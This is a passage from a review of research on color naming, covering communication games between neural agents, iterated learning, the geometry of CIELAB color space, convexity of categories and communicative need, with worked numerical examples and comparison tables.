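Discreteness more plausibly explains low complexity, but it doesn't guarantee that either. The agents in Carlsson and colleagues' version of the reconstruction game used discrete words throughout, yet their vocabularies were too complex. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, compared two kinds of discrete channel in a color discrimination game. Words were arbitrary slots in the first kind and points in a continuous space in the second, where the speaker's output snapped to the nearest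 word. Both channels sent one word at a time, yet agents with the second kind typically developed more complex vocabularies. To match the individual languages of the survey, Tucker and colleagues had to add an explicit penalty on complexity and vary its strength.

Chaabouni and colleagues make a narrower and much better supported claim in their discussion. Their networks don't tire or try to save effort when they speak, so laziness specific to living speakers can't be the only cause of simple, efficient vocabularies. Kågebäck and colleagues' 2020 results are consistent with this, although they used a different game and a different source of simplicity. Chaabouni and colleagues point out that the message noise in that experiment also made the channel more discrete, which may be why the two studies converged.

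Even a complete explanation of color words might not explain color categories. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* notes that infants seem to treat colors categorically before they can speak, as do various animals, and cites a patient who had trouble naming colors but could still sort them into categories. If some color categories exist before anyone has words for them, a discrete channel can't have created them, though it could still affect how many get a name.

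## Does the shape of color space decide where one word ends and the next begins?

A discrete channel may explain why agents use few words, but it doesn't explain which colors each word covers. The layout of CIELAB can determine this only if it favors some divisions of the chips over others, which a perfectly regular layout would not do.

Suppose six chips form a ring, as hues do, and each of three words covers two neighboring chips. The words can pair the chips as 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, or as 2–3, 4–5 and 6–1. If all neighbors are 30 units apart, the two versions are rotations of each other, so they get the same score on any measure that uses only distances. One such measure is well-formedness, which is higher when similar chips share a word and dissimilar chips don't. Counting only the six pairs of neighbors, both versions score 3.0 on this even ring. If the gaps instead alternate between 15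 and 45 units, starting with 15 between chips 1 and 2, the first version scores 5.0 and the second scores 1.0.

Both versions are also perfectly convex on either ring, because no chip lies between two neighbors. Requiring words to be convex therefore rules out neither version, even when the spacing strongly favors one.

### Cutting up an irregular solid

The real chips form an irregular solid in CIELAB, with vivid light yellows but only pale light blues. The range of colors on an ordinary screen is similarly uneven. The most vivid yellow has a lightness of 97 and a chroma of 97, the most vivid blue has a lightness of 32 and a chroma of 134, and the most vivid cyan has a lightness of 91 and a chroma of only 50. In 1997 Kimberly Jameson and Roy D'Andrade suggested that the solid's irregular shape might explain why unrelated languages name similar regions of color.

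Regier, Kay and Khetarpal tested the idea in 2007 using their well-formedness score. A program searched for the highest-scoring ways to divide the chips among three, four, five and six words, and the results resembled the naming systems of some survey languages. The researchers also rotated each real system around the hue circle, which usually lowered its score. Rotation would have made no difference on a perfectly regular solid, so real languages seem to place their words to fit the solid's bulges.

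The clustering by Kågebäck and colleagues, which also maximizes well-formedness, matched human languages between 56% and 75% as well as they matched each other, measured by the adjusted Rand index at the vocabulary sizes reported earlier. So distances in color space, together with the number of words, account for a good part of the pattern.

The method needs the number of words as an input, though, and it gives a single best division for each number, while languages with the same number of words often divide colors differently. Jraissati and Douven's poor results for eleven categories also suggest that the distances are a better guide to small vocabularies than to large ones.

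### Changing what simulated people can tell apart

A match between languages' color words and the color space doesn't show that the space caused the match. In a simulation, experimenters can change the agents' perception and see whether their vocabularies change too, as Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues (2010) did in *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns*.

The agents see each color as a point on a line from 0 to 1, which represents wavelength. People can detect smaller changes of wavelength in some parts of the spectrum than in others, and the smallest change they can detect at a given point is called the just-noticeable difference. In some simulated populations, this threshold varied along the line as it does in people. In others it was constant at 0.0143, the average of the human values, which divides the line into about 70 steps.

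In each round, two agents from a population of 50 see two colors that are at least a threshold distance apart, and only the speaker knows which is the topic. If both colors fall into the same category for the speaker, the speaker splits that category, and each part keeps the old words and gains a new one. The speaker then sends its preferred word for the topic's category, and the hearer picks the color that fits the word. If the hearer picks the topic, both agents drop all other words for that category. Otherwise, the hearer learns the speaker's word.

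At first the categories multiply and the agents use many different words for them. Once they agree on the words, each word spreads over adjacent categories and merges them. This merging nearly stops after about 10,000 games per agent, by which time the agents agree on 90% to 100% of the line and share roughly 10 to 20 broad categories.

Baronchelli and colleagues grouped populations into "worlds" of 50, artificial counterparts to the World Color Survey, and measured how much the vocabularies in each world differed. Their measure, taken from Kay and Regier's study, adds up the distances from the center of each color word in one language to the nearest center in another, for every pair of languages. Worlds with the constant threshold were on average 1.14 times as dispersed as worlds with the human threshold. In Kay and Regier's study, the randomly rotated surveys were also 1.14 times as dispersed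 as the real one.

The two kinds of world differed only in the threshold, so within the model the threshold must have caused the difference in results. Comparisons of real languages cannot give such strong evidence of cause, because researchers cannot raise a community of people with a flat threshold. *Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation* (Gong, Gao and colleagues, 2019) describes a later model that also produced patterns like those in the survey when its color stimuli reflected human perceptual constraints.

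The word centers in human-threshold worlds were only about 12% closer together than in the others, and two populations with the same human threshold still ended up with different vocabularies. Populations with a constant threshold developed shared words just as well, but put them in less predictable places. The threshold therefore influences the categories but does not determine them. Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi (2015) found in *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* that each group's history adds its own constraints.

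The exact match at 1.14 is probably partly luck. The simulation's figure comes from a line of wavelengths, and the survey's comes from a three-dimensional space. The line leaves out lightness, chroma and magenta, which no single wavelength produces. The simulated populations also had more words for hues alone than English has basic color words in total. When the researchers varied the population size, the number of colors in a scene and the stopping time, the results stayed within 10% of the survey's, which is a loose margin for a difference of 14%. The measure also compares only the centers of words, so it doesn't directly test where one word gives way to the next.

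The threshold affects the agents only through the choice of scenes. They can tell any two points on the line apart, but colors closer than the threshold never appear together. The threshold therefore determines which distinctions the agents need, much like the minimum distance between target and distractor in Chaabouni and colleagues' game. For agents that receive CIELAB coordinates, the color space already contains a rough version of the human curve, because its designers spaced colors by how different they look.

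### Convex words and easy words

In his 2000 book *Conceptual Spaces*, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors treats concepts as regions in spaces whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or weight. He defines a natural property as a convex region of such a space, and argues that most properties expressed by simple words are natural. Applied to color, this means that any shade on the straight line between two greens must also be green.

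In 2010, the linguist Gerhard Jäger used the World Color Survey to test whether color categories are convex. Individual answers are noisy, so he first cleaned up the categories with principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that reproduce most of the variation in the data. He then checked how well planes in CIELAB separate the categories, since a plane can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. The planes separated them well enough for him to conclude that color categories are convex. The cleaning favors this result somewhat, because it removes individual speakers' oddities along with the noise.

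If human color words are convex, one possible explanation is that convex words are easier to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) argue for this in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* and describe an experiment they ran in 2020 to test it. They generated many artificial color systems that each divided CIELAB into seven categories and varied widely in convexity. They gave neural networks a fixed amount of training in assigning each point to its category, then tested them on points they hadn't seen. The networks classified more of these points correctly when the color system was more convex.

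Convexity predicted this better than other simple geometric properties of the systems. It still mattered after the researchers controlled for linear separability, which is whether a single plane can cut a category off from everything else. A category can be convex without being linearly separable. Gray, for example, can be convex, but it lies in the middle of the color space with other colors on every side, so no single plane can isolate it.

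The result makes sense given how these networks work. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the three coordinates, so the points where it switches from low to high lie on a plane. A network can enclose a convex region with a few such planes, but a category made of scattered patches needs many more. The networks also tend to give similar outputs for neighboring points, which helps with a convex category but often causes errors with a scattered one.

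Shuffling the coordinates among the colors would make an easy system of color words hard to learn and some scattered system easy. "Easy to learn" therefore means easy for a learner that gets its colors in the color space's original arrangement. It is reasonable to assume this arrangement for people, who also see similar shades as similar, but the experiment then shows a consequence of the color space, not a separate reason for words to follow it.

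A word that is easy to learn does not necessarily stay convex in use. Zhang and colleagues first taught agents English color words, and the agents made those words much less convex once they began to play with each other.

### Random words that beat human ones

The random systems that Carlsson and colleagues built are the best evidence that the color space settles only part of the matter. The probability of using word w for chip c falls with the distance d between the chip and the word's randomly placed center:

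S(w|c) ∝ exp(−η × d²)

All words in a system share one value of η, between 0.001 and 0.005, which sets how sharp the borders between them are. In a system with two words, if a chip is 20 units from one center and 40 from the other, a speaker uses the nearer word 77% of the time at η = 0.001 and 99.8% of the time at η = 0.005.

The regions in which each word is the most likely choice are convex by construction. Two words are equally likely for a chip when it is equally far from both centers, x₁ and x₂, which means that

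d₁² − d₂² = 2c·(x₂ − x₁) + |x₁|² − |x₂|² = 0

where c now stands for the chip's position. The squared terms in c cancel, so this equation describes a flat plane. Every word's region thus has only flat sides and bulges inward nowhere. Random centers and distances in CIELAB are enough to produce this, without anyone learning or communicating anything.

Carlsson and colleagues counted one of these systems as unlike any survey language if its gNID to the closest one was above 0.29. They chose this cutoff by pairing each of three survey languages with a random system that looked clearly different and taking the smallest gNID among the pairs. The 302 systems above the cutoff, the 38% mentioned earlier, had an average gNID of 0.38 to the closest language.

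The cutoff rests on three examples, so a different choice would change the percentage. With 110 human languages to match, the other 62% of random scatters of centers in CIELAB resembled at least one, which is a substantial success for geometry alone.

Geometry and efficiency together do not single out human vocabularies. The 302 unfamiliar random systems were more efficient than the survey languages and slightly more efficient than the human-like random systems. Agents that changed their vocabularies only to become more efficient in CIELAB would have no reason to leave these unfamiliar systems for human ones.

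A second set of artificial systems ignored lightness. Carlsson and colleagues divided the survey's chart into three to ten groups of hue columns, as equal in size as possible, so that each word covers a slice of the hue circle from its lightest to its darkest chips. Like slices of cake, these regions are convex as long as each spans less than half the circle.

| Systems | Convexity | Ease of learning | Efficiency |
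|---|---|---|---|
| Survey languages | High | Good | High |
| Random centers in CIELAB | Slightly higher | At least as good | Higher |
| Slices of hue | Slightly higher | At least as good | Not especially high |

The survey languages may be slightly less convex only because the data from real speakers contain noise.

To measure ease of learning, the researchers trained a network on 300 color–word pairs from a system and compared the system it learned with the original. Because some chips came up more than once, the pairs covered at most about 60% of the 330 chips on average, and the network had to generalize to the rest. The survey languages were no easier to learn than either kind of artificial system.

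The hue slices are probably inefficient for two reasons. A single word covers chips that differ by about 70 units in lightness, so the listener is very unsure which chip the speaker meant. The system also gives different words to the palest chips of different hues, which lie close together near white, although a speaker can barely tell some of them apart.

These findings don't contradict the 2020 learning experiment. Its artificial systems ranged from very scattered to nearly convex, and convexity made a clear difference over that range. The survey languages, the random centers and the hue slices are all at the convex end, so convexity can explain little of the difference between them. Finer differences among convex systems may still matter. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik cite a 2025 study by Igor Douven that compared only convex systems and found other features of natural ones that are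 associated with differences in learning. Gärdenfors and Jäger told Carlsson and colleagues that they were comfortable with the view that convexity is necessary for a human-like category but not sufficient.

### The borders that geometry leaves open

Geometry excludes nearly all the ways to divide 330 chips among a few words, because they scatter each word across the color space. No language in the survey does this. But many tidy divisions remain. If four words each cover ten neighboring columns of hue, the first border can go in any of ten places, and in all ten versions each word covers a roughly convex region.

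Imel and Zaslavsky trained a simple classifier to pick out each real survey language from its rotated versions by comparing scores for convexity and inefficiency. Dropping convexity lowered the classifier's log-likelihood, a measure of how well it predicts the right answers, by about 22, while dropping inefficiency lowered it by about 3,700. They argue that efficiency may also explain why color words look convex, since the optimal systems are mostly convex. This reverses Gärdenfors's suggestion that convexity helps to make communication efficient.

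Efficiency also depends on how often people need to talk about each color, which the shape of the space doesn't determine. Imel and Zaslavsky prove that for any convex system there is a world in which it is useless. Suppose that the colors and the distances between them stay the same, but a community with four words only ever needs to discuss shades that fall under one of them. The listener then learns nothing from hearing that word, whereas four words that divided those shades equally would convey 2 bits. The useless system would still count as efficient under the information bottleneck, because its complexity is also zero, but not under a measure that counts words.

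There is evidence for such effects outside color. Languages in cold regions, for example, are less likely to use one word for both ice and snow. Some words also seem to break the convexity rule. Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, has terms that grandparents and grandchildren use for each other, and it is hard to draw a family tree on which such a term covers a convex region.

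The shape of color space narrows the choice to words that cover compact regions and favors some positions for those regions, especially when there are few words. It doesn't determine how many words a language has or pick a single set of borders. Carlsson and colleagues found that simulated generations of learners can move even the unfamiliar random systems toward human ones, which suggests that pressures other than geometry also shape color naming.

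### Creatures that see color but have no words for it

If the shape of color space were enough to create color categories, animals with similar color vision should have similar categories without language. Macaques are a good test because they have nearly the same three kinds of cone cell as people and similar visual circuits in the brain.

Daniel Garside, Bevil Conway and colleagues tested whether monkeys sort colors into categories in *The origin of color categories*, published in 2025. The monkeys saw a color and then had to find its match among several options. If a monkey sorts colors into categories, its mistakes should be biased toward the typical color of the category. Mistakes can also be biased because the experimenters' color space is uneven, with equal steps looking larger in some places than in others, so the researchers simulated this effect to avoid mistaking it for a category.

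Researchers who tested macaques found no evidence that the monkeys shared color categories. One monkey showed signs of a private category, which suggests that macaques can form color categories. The researchers concluded that the color categories people share must depend on language or on other mental abilities that macaques lack.

This is hard to reconcile with the reports, mentioned earlier, that infants and various animals treat colors categorically. Part of the disagreement may come from earlier experiments that took equal steps in an uneven color space, whose distortions could have looked like categories. But a matching task may not draw on whatever categories an animal has, and results from a few monkeys can't establish what a species is unable to do.

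Another animal experiment supports the more modest role of geometry. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik cite work by Emmanuel Chemla, Isabelle Dautriche and colleagues in which baboons, like adult humans, learned convex rules more easily than non-convex ones, so a preference for convex categories doesn't require language. But a color space much like ours was not enough to make individual macaques agree on where the categories lie.

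## What besides the color space makes agents' categories resemble human ones?

Pairs of agents that only play a communication game develop efficient color words, but their categories often look unlike human ones. One difference from human languages is that nobody else has to learn the agents' words. In 2012 the linguist Stephen Levinson suggested that systems of word meanings might become efficient through iterated learning, in which each generation learns its language from the output of the one before. Other researchers have tried to explain the mismatch with human categories by the lack of a direct penalty on complex vocabularies, or by how often people need to mention each color.

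### Passing the words on

Carlsson and colleagues simulated iterated learning with an algorithm that Ren and colleagues had published in 2020. Each generation has a new speaker and a new listener, whose networks start from random weights, and it goes through three phases:

1. Learning: the speaker trains on 300 examples, each a color chip with the word that the previous speaker gave it. The listener then practices the reconstruction game with this speaker, whose weights stay fixed.
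2. Interaction: the two agents play the same game, and both now adjust their weights to earn more reward, which can change what the words mean.
3. Transmission: the program draws 300 chips, with repeats, and records the speaker's word for each. The next generation learns from these examples.

The first generation learns randomly assigned words. A chain stops after 250 generations, or sooner if complexity and accuracy have varied by less than 0.1 bit over the last ten.

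Rare words disappear because each new speaker learns from only 300 examples. If all chips were equally common, a word used for a single chip would be missing from the examples 40% of the time, and the next speaker could not learn it. A word for three chips would be missing about 6% of the time, and a word for ten chips about once in 10,000 times. The new speaker also has to guess the names of chips it never saw. It tends to use the word for a neighboring chip, so scattered words become more compact.

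Carlsson and colleagues ran 100 chains for each vocabulary size from three to ten words, and 100 more in which the agents had 100 words available. The final vocabularies had a median inefficiency of 0.07 bits. All of them fell within the complexity range of the survey's languages, even those from the 100-word chains.

The more informative test started from the 302 random systems that were efficient but unlike any survey language. The chains reduced their average gNID to the closest survey language from 0.38 to 0.25, which is below the 0.29 that Carlsson and colleagues used as the cutoff for "unlike". Median inefficiency fell only from 0.09 to 0.07 bits, so the chains made these systems much more similar to human ones but only slightly more efficient.

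When they also ran the algorithm without communication, the vocabularies were efficient but tended to be simpler than human ones, and about 6% of them ended with one word covering all colors. When they removed later generations instead, the vocabularies were often more complex than any language in the survey. This fits an argument by Carr and colleagues (2020) that learning pushes languages toward simplicity, while communication pushes them toward informativeness.

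The communication-only result is the weaker half of this comparison, because those agents played only 50,000 rounds, less than a hundredth of the number that the pairs trained by Chaabouni and colleagues needed. With more rounds, some of their vocabularies might have become simpler, as some codes did in Kharitonov and colleagues' experiment.

Three-word vocabularies are a useful test because the optimal system has a yellow category, while the survey languages have black, white and red. Carlsson and colleagues grouped their three-word results by gNID and found two clusters, a larger one resembling the human pattern and a smaller one resembling the optimum. They suggest that the human pattern is slightly less efficient but easier for a language to reach by gradual change.

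The match was less complete for four-word vocabularies. Of these, 93% resembled both the optimal system and a survey language. The other 7% had separate words for blue and green but no clear word for dark colors, a combination that no language in the survey has.

### Chains of human learners

Xu, Dowman and Griffiths ran a human version of these chains in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*. They had 30 chains of 13 people, who did not communicate with each other. Each participant saw six example colors for each of a language's invented words, then chose one of the words for each of the survey's 330 colors. The next person's examples came from these answers. The languages had two to six words, so a participant saw only 12 to 36 examples, which stayed on the screen throughout.

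In the 20 chains that began with randomly assigned words, the systems quickly became more regular and more like those in the survey. From the fourth person on, they were not significantly farther from the survey's languages than individual survey speakers' answers were. The distance measure compares how two systems group the chips and doesn't use CIELAB, so the match doesn't depend on that color space. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* notes that the categories that emerged in the three-word chains were dark, light and red. Most of Carlsson and colleagues' simulated chains also arrived at this pattern, which the optimal systems miss.

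The outcome of such a chain depends on the people in it. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) showed mathematically that when learners update their beliefs by the rules of probability, the chain eventually reflects only their initial expectations, whatever the first language was. The experiment's participants were all English speakers in Berkeley, so their expectations may have come partly from English.

Xu and colleagues therefore asked nine other English speakers to sort the same colors with six English words. These speakers' systems were much more like each other than like the systems at the ends of the chains. People in the chains were evidently not just relabeling English categories, but the chains had moved closer to English, so English may still have had a weaker influence. Only chains of people who speak very different languages could settle this, and the researchers point out that collecting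 them would take as much work as the survey itself.

### Can a single learner do it?

Gyevnar and colleagues asked whether individual learning might be enough to explain why color words are efficient. They simulated a learner with a self-organizing map, a grid of 13 by 13 cells that each store a color and a word. For every example, the program finds the best-matching cell and shifts it and its neighbors toward the example. The neighborhood starts large and then shrinks, so the learner begins with one word for nearly everything and gradually separates the colors. An earlier study found that such maps make some of the same mistakes as children, who often apply a color word too widely.

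The 50 learners trained on each survey language started at almost zero complexity and stayed close to the information-bottleneck limit curve as their vocabularies grew. They did so even when learning a rotated version of a language that lay farther from the curve. Their final vocabularies also tended to be slightly more efficient than the language they had learned from, which over many generations would pull a language toward the curve.

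The learners acquired the real languages more accurately than the rotated ones. This comparison favors the real languages, because the researchers compared each one with its rotation farthest from the curve. But Carlsson and colleagues found that human systems were no easier to learn than systems based on random centers in CIELAB or slices of hue.

The map had difficulty learning optimal systems with a complexity above about 2.5 bits, which Gyevnar and colleagues suggest might explain why no survey language is much more complex. But the map itself is biased against large vocabularies, because it has only 169 cells for 330 chips and each update changes a whole neighborhood of cells, which favors using several cells for each word.

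One proposed explanation for the learners' efficiency is that a learner extends words to similar colors, and the theory assumes that a speaker's meaning is also spread over similar colors. Learning is then nearly the same compression problem as communicating. Both measures of similarity come from CIELAB, so this explanation still depends on the color space. It explains why a learner's vocabulary would be efficient but not why it would be human-like.

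### Charging agents for complexity

Instead of waiting for simplicity to emerge over generations, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, built it into what the agents try to achieve. Their agents maximize

λᵤ × utility − λᵢ × distortion − λc × complexity

where the three λs are weights that the experimenter chooses. Utility depends on whether the listener picks the target instead of the distractor. Distortion is the gap between what the speaker saw and what the listener reconstructs from the word, so low distortion means an informative word. Complexity means the same as in the information bottleneck.

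Utility and informativeness can favor different vocabularies. If the distractor is always very different from the target, agents with one word for both red and orange win as many games as agents with two. The listener's reconstruction is still more accurate with two words, so the distortion term rewards separating red from orange.

Their training method, VQ-VIB (vector-quantized variational information bottleneck), makes it possible to charge for complexity while the speaker sends single words. In the main version, a round of the color game works like this:

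1. The speaker's network receives the target's CIELAB coordinates, with some random noise, and turns them into a cloud of probability in an abstract space. The program draws one point from the cloud.
2. Each word also has a position in this space, which training can change. The speaker sends the word closest to the drawn point.
3. One part of the listener's network uses the word's position to reconstruct what the speaker saw.
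4. Another part compares the reconstruction with the target and the distractor and picks one of them.

The complexity penalty grows with the difference between the speaker's cloud and a standard cloud centered on zero. Suppose the space has one dimension, all clouds have a standard deviation of 1, and two words lie at equal distances on either side of zero. If the cloud for reds is centered on 2 and the cloud for greens on −2, the speaker sends the wrong word only 2.3% of the time, and the penalty is 2.9 bits. With centers at 0.5 and −0.5, the penalty drops to 0.18 bits, but the speaker sends the wrong word 31% of the time. The penalty is an upper limit on the real complexity, which can't exceed 1 bit with two words. Raising the penalty's weight pulls the clouds together until the agents stop using some of their words.

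Tucker and colleagues first trained the agents to communicate well, with weights of 1 on utility and informativeness, and then raised the weight on complexity in small steps. This took a single pair of agents from complex to simple vocabularies, covering the range of the survey's languages. In the simplest vocabulary, the agents used five words.

| System | gNID to human languages | Distance from the limit curve |
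|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB agents | 0.151 | 0.024 |
| One-hot words, rewarded only for utility | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| VQ-VAE (words with positions, no charge for complexity) | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Information-bottleneck optimum | 0.18 | 0 |

When one-hot agents, whose words are arbitrary symbols, trained with the informativeness and complexity terms, they got results similar to VQ-VIB agents. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from the training objective and much less from giving words positions in a space.

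The gNID values in the table are averages over the survey's languages, each compared with the closest artificial system. This favors methods that produce many vocabularies, because each language has more systems it could match. The utility-only agents varied only when the experimenters changed the number of available words. Carlsson and colleagues instead compared each artificial system with the closest language, so their 0.25 is not directly comparable with the 0.151 here.

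A more basic objection is that the agents' training objective resembles the efficiency measure. The agents minimize complexity and distortion, with noise modeled on the blur in that measure, so we should expect them to fall near the limit curve. Their resemblance to human languages is better evidence because gNID, which measures it, is not part of the objective. But Tucker and colleagues also added a small penalty on using many words evenly, and they report that it made the agents' systems more human-like at a given level of complexity. This penalty could explain some or all of the agents' small advantage over the theoretical optimum (0.151 against 0.18).

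The generational model partly answers this objection. Carlsson and colleagues trained their agents without a complexity penalty, and the vocabularies stayed simple because each generation learned from a limited number of examples. They conclude that an explicit penalty may be unnecessary. A penalty is still convenient for studying why languages differ in complexity, because the experimenter can set it to any level, but neither approach explains why a particular community ends up at a particular level.

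Both studies also relied on human data, drawing the colors in the game according to frequencies that Zaslavsky's team had inferred from the survey for its 2018 efficiency study. The agents therefore practiced most with the colors that human naming systems seem to favor, which may have made their vocabularies somewhat more human-like. The frequencies can't explain the differences among Carlsson and colleagues' versions of the algorithm, since all the versions used the same ones.

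### How often people need each color

How often people need to mention a color, called its communicative need, could shape vocabularies even if everyone sees colors the same way. Suppose four colors lie at positions 0, 20, 40 and 60 on a line, a language has two words, and the listener guesses the average color for the word it hears. In one case, people mention all four colors equally often. In the other, the colors at 0 and 20 each come up 45% of the time and the other two 5% each.

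| Colors under each word | Average squared error, equal need | Average squared error, unequal need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 20; 40 and 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 0; 20, 40 and 60 | 200 | 84 |

If people need to mention all the colors equally often, the best border lies in the middle. If they mention some more than others, the best border moves to between 0 and 20, because separating the two most frequently mentioned colors improves guesses overall, even though guesses about the rare colors are poor. The color space is the same in both cases.

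Evidence that need matters for real languages came from Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*. They scored each color by its surprisal, which is communication cost (the listener's surprise, in bits) worked out for one color at a time:

S(c) = Σ p(w|c) log₂[1 / p(c|w)]

Here p(w|c) is the probability that people use word w for color c, and p(c|w) is the probability that someone using w means color c. A color tends to have low surprisal if the words people use for it cover few other colors. Across the survey's 110 languages, warm colors (reds, oranges and yellows) had lower surprisal than blues and greens. The researchers found the same pattern in their own tests with speakers of English, Bolivian Spanish and Tsimane', a language of the Bolivian Amazon.

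Gibson and colleagues then looked at 20,000 photographs in which people had marked the main object. The objects tended to be warm-colored and the backgrounds blue or green. Colors that appeared more often in objects also had lower surprisal. They concluded that people name warm colors more precisely because they talk about warm-colored things more often.

In another experiment, Gibson and colleagues showed people two objects that differed only in color, one after the other, and asked what each was. Tsimane' speakers used color words much less often than English speakers did. But they used these words more for manufactured objects, such as cups and combs, than for fruit and vegetables, which suggests that industrial goods make color words more useful.

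Perception offers another explanation for the finer naming of warm colors. *Do we feel colours?*, a review of 128 years of research on colors and emotions, attributes the pattern to communicative need but also notes that people can detect smaller physical differences among warm colors than among cool ones. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, tested how much the color space alone could explain. For each language, they divided the 80 chips that Gibson and colleagues had used into as many categories as the language had, using k-means to group chips that were close in CIELAB. The resulting artificial systems were also more precise for warm colors than for cool ones.

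The photographs don't rule out this explanation. Colors that appeared more often in objects also tended to be farther from gray, so the objects may have been vivid because vivid colors attract attention. Gibson and colleagues had acknowledged a similar possibility, that fruit evolved warm colors so that primates would notice it and spread its seeds.

Even so, Zaslavsky and colleagues found signs of need that the color space can't explain. For any naming system, they could calculate the needs for which its words would convey the most information. By their rule, people should need one color twice as often as another if its surprisal is 1 bit lower. The needs they calculated from real languages were highest for light and dark colors, with only a weak preference for warm ones. Under these needs, the gap in precision between warm and cool colors disappeared, so that gap depends heavily on the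 assumed needs.

The researchers then checked which needs followed the rule when paired with the real naming systems. The needs calculated from the artificial systems fitted poorly (a correlation of 0.32), but the frequencies of colors in photographed objects fitted well (0.83). The photographs are independent of the naming data, so they are better evidence than needs calculated from languages, which are almost bound to fit those same languages.

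### Different needs for different languages

All these calculations assumed the same needs for every language. In *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) estimated needs separately for 130 languages, using data from the World Color Survey and Berlin and Kay's earlier study. They inferred the needs from the colors that speakers had picked as the best example of each word, assuming that the best example is the average of the word's colors, weighted by need.

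The four-color example shows how to infer needs from this assumption. If one word covers 20, 40 and 60, its average is 40 when people mention all three equally often, but about 25 when they mostly mention the color at 20. Speakers who choose a color near 25 as the best example are therefore likely to need the colors around 20 most. Many sets of needs would fit the same best examples, and the method picks the most even set.

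Averaged over all the languages, people needed some colors, such as bright yellows and reds, up to 36 times as much as others, such as browns and blue-green pastels. Twomey and colleagues then predicted how each survey language would divide the chips and compared the predictions with the names speakers gave in a separate task. For 84% of languages, predictions were better when they used the language's own needs than when they assumed equal needs. Both shared needs and differences in need between languages contributed to the improvement.

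The names and the best examples came from the same speakers, so this is not a fully independent test. A word's best example normally lies within the region the word names, so it gives the model some information about where that region is. Twomey and colleagues also had to assume that speakers use all their basic color words about equally often. They checked whether people choose the most vivid chips as best examples, and found only a small correlation (0.13) between vividness and average need.

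The needs of individual languages differed from the average almost as much as the average differed from an equal need for every color. Communities that lived close together or in the same type of natural environment had slightly more similar needs, but belonging to the same language family made no significant difference. The color words of Waorani, a language of Ecuador, fit the shape of the color space poorly. Twomey and colleagues infer that its speakers have an unusually high need to refer to white and medium blues, and their model predicts the Waorani words well when it uses these needs.

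The estimates for the 130 languages would allow an experiment that Chaabouni and colleagues could not run for lack of data. Researchers could train a separate group of agents with each language's needs and check whether the group's vocabulary resembles that language's more than the others'. If it did, need would explain differences between languages that a shared color space cannot.

### When people play the game

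In *The color communication game*, Brown and Lindsey (2023) had 70 English-speaking pairs and 63 Somali-speaking pairs play a game similar to the agents' reconstruction game. One player named 30 colors, and the other then saw each name and picked the color it seemed to refer to.

How the two players named the same colors should show how well they could communicate. If both players used the same 16 words identically and equally often, each word would carry 4 bits. Real pairs fell about 1.7 bits short of such a maximum, because partners often used different words for the same color or the same word for different colors. When the English speakers played again, knowing this time that someone would have to identify the colors, they used an average of 26 terms instead of 21, but the shared information estimated from their naming did not increase significantly.

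Yet the listeners did better than the naming data predicted, and Somali speakers picked the right color 1.9 times as often as predicted. People understand many words they wouldn't have chosen themselves, and a naming task that allows one word per color doesn't measure this knowledge. Studies that calculate efficiency from such data, including those based on the World Color Survey, may underestimate how well individual speakers understand each other.

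A speaker and a listener that have trained together share one vocabulary, and when the speaker varies its word for a chip, the variation comes from random draws within one network. In a surveyed human language, much of the variation comes from different people preferring different words. An agent can therefore match how often a language's speakers use each word without behaving like any one of them.

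Brown and Lindsey's listeners also tended to choose typical examples. Someone who heard "blue" might avoid a dark blue, perhaps reasoning that the speaker would have called it "navy". The agents aren't trained to consider which other words the speaker might have used. Carlsson and colleagues say their simulation lacks context and this kind of inference, among other things, and leave open whether their result would hold if these were included.

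## What happens to human color words when agents learn them and then use them with each other?

In NeLLCom-Lex, Zhang and colleagues start the agents with English color words, whereas Carlsson and colleagues' agents invented their own. The speaker in NeLLCom-Lex also sees which other colors the listener might confuse with the target before it chooses a word, which Carlsson and colleagues' speaker did not. Because Zhang and colleagues know what each word meant at the start, they can measure how its meaning changes once the agents use it with each other.

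### The human games behind the words

The English words come from a two-player online game that Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues (2017) describe in *Colors in Context*. Both players saw the same three color patches, but only the speaker knew which was the target. The speaker typed a message, and the listener clicked on a patch. The final collection contains 53,365 messages from 948 games.

The researchers measured color differences with CIEDE2000 and kept them all above 5 so that people could see them. A third of the rounds were "far", with all three colors more than 20 units apart. Another third were "close", with all three within 20 units of each other. In the remaining "split" rounds, one distractor was within 20 units of the target and the other was not.

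| | Far | Split | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener picked the target | 97% | 90% | 83% |
| Words per message | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Messages with a superlative ("the bluest one") | 2.2% | 6.1% | 16.7% |
| Messages with a very specific color word | 7.0% | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Rounds that Zhang and colleagues used | 9,309 | 3,886 | 2,239 |

When the colors were similar, people mostly added words. They used very specific color words hardly more often than in easy rounds.

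The agents can send only one word per message, so Zhang and colleagues used data that Gualdoni and Boleda (2024) had prepared for *Why do objects have many names?*, which include only the rounds that people won with a one-word message. These 15,434 rounds contain 49 different words. They include 59% of the original far rounds but only 14% of the close ones, so the close rounds that remain are those in which one word happened to be enough.

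### Informativeness, context ease and drift

Gualdoni and Boleda wanted to know why a language has several words for the same color, such as "purple" and "magenta". They measured how much a word reveals about a color with a simple formula:

informativeness = 100 / S

S is the average CIELAB distance between all pairs of colors that people called by that word. Suppose people use a word for three grays with lightness 50, 60 and 80. The distances are 10, 20 and 30, so S is 20 and the informativeness is 5. If people also use the word for a gray with lightness 20, S rises to about 32 and the informativeness falls to 3.2. In the English data, "magenta" has an informativeness of 2.93 and "purple" 2.30.

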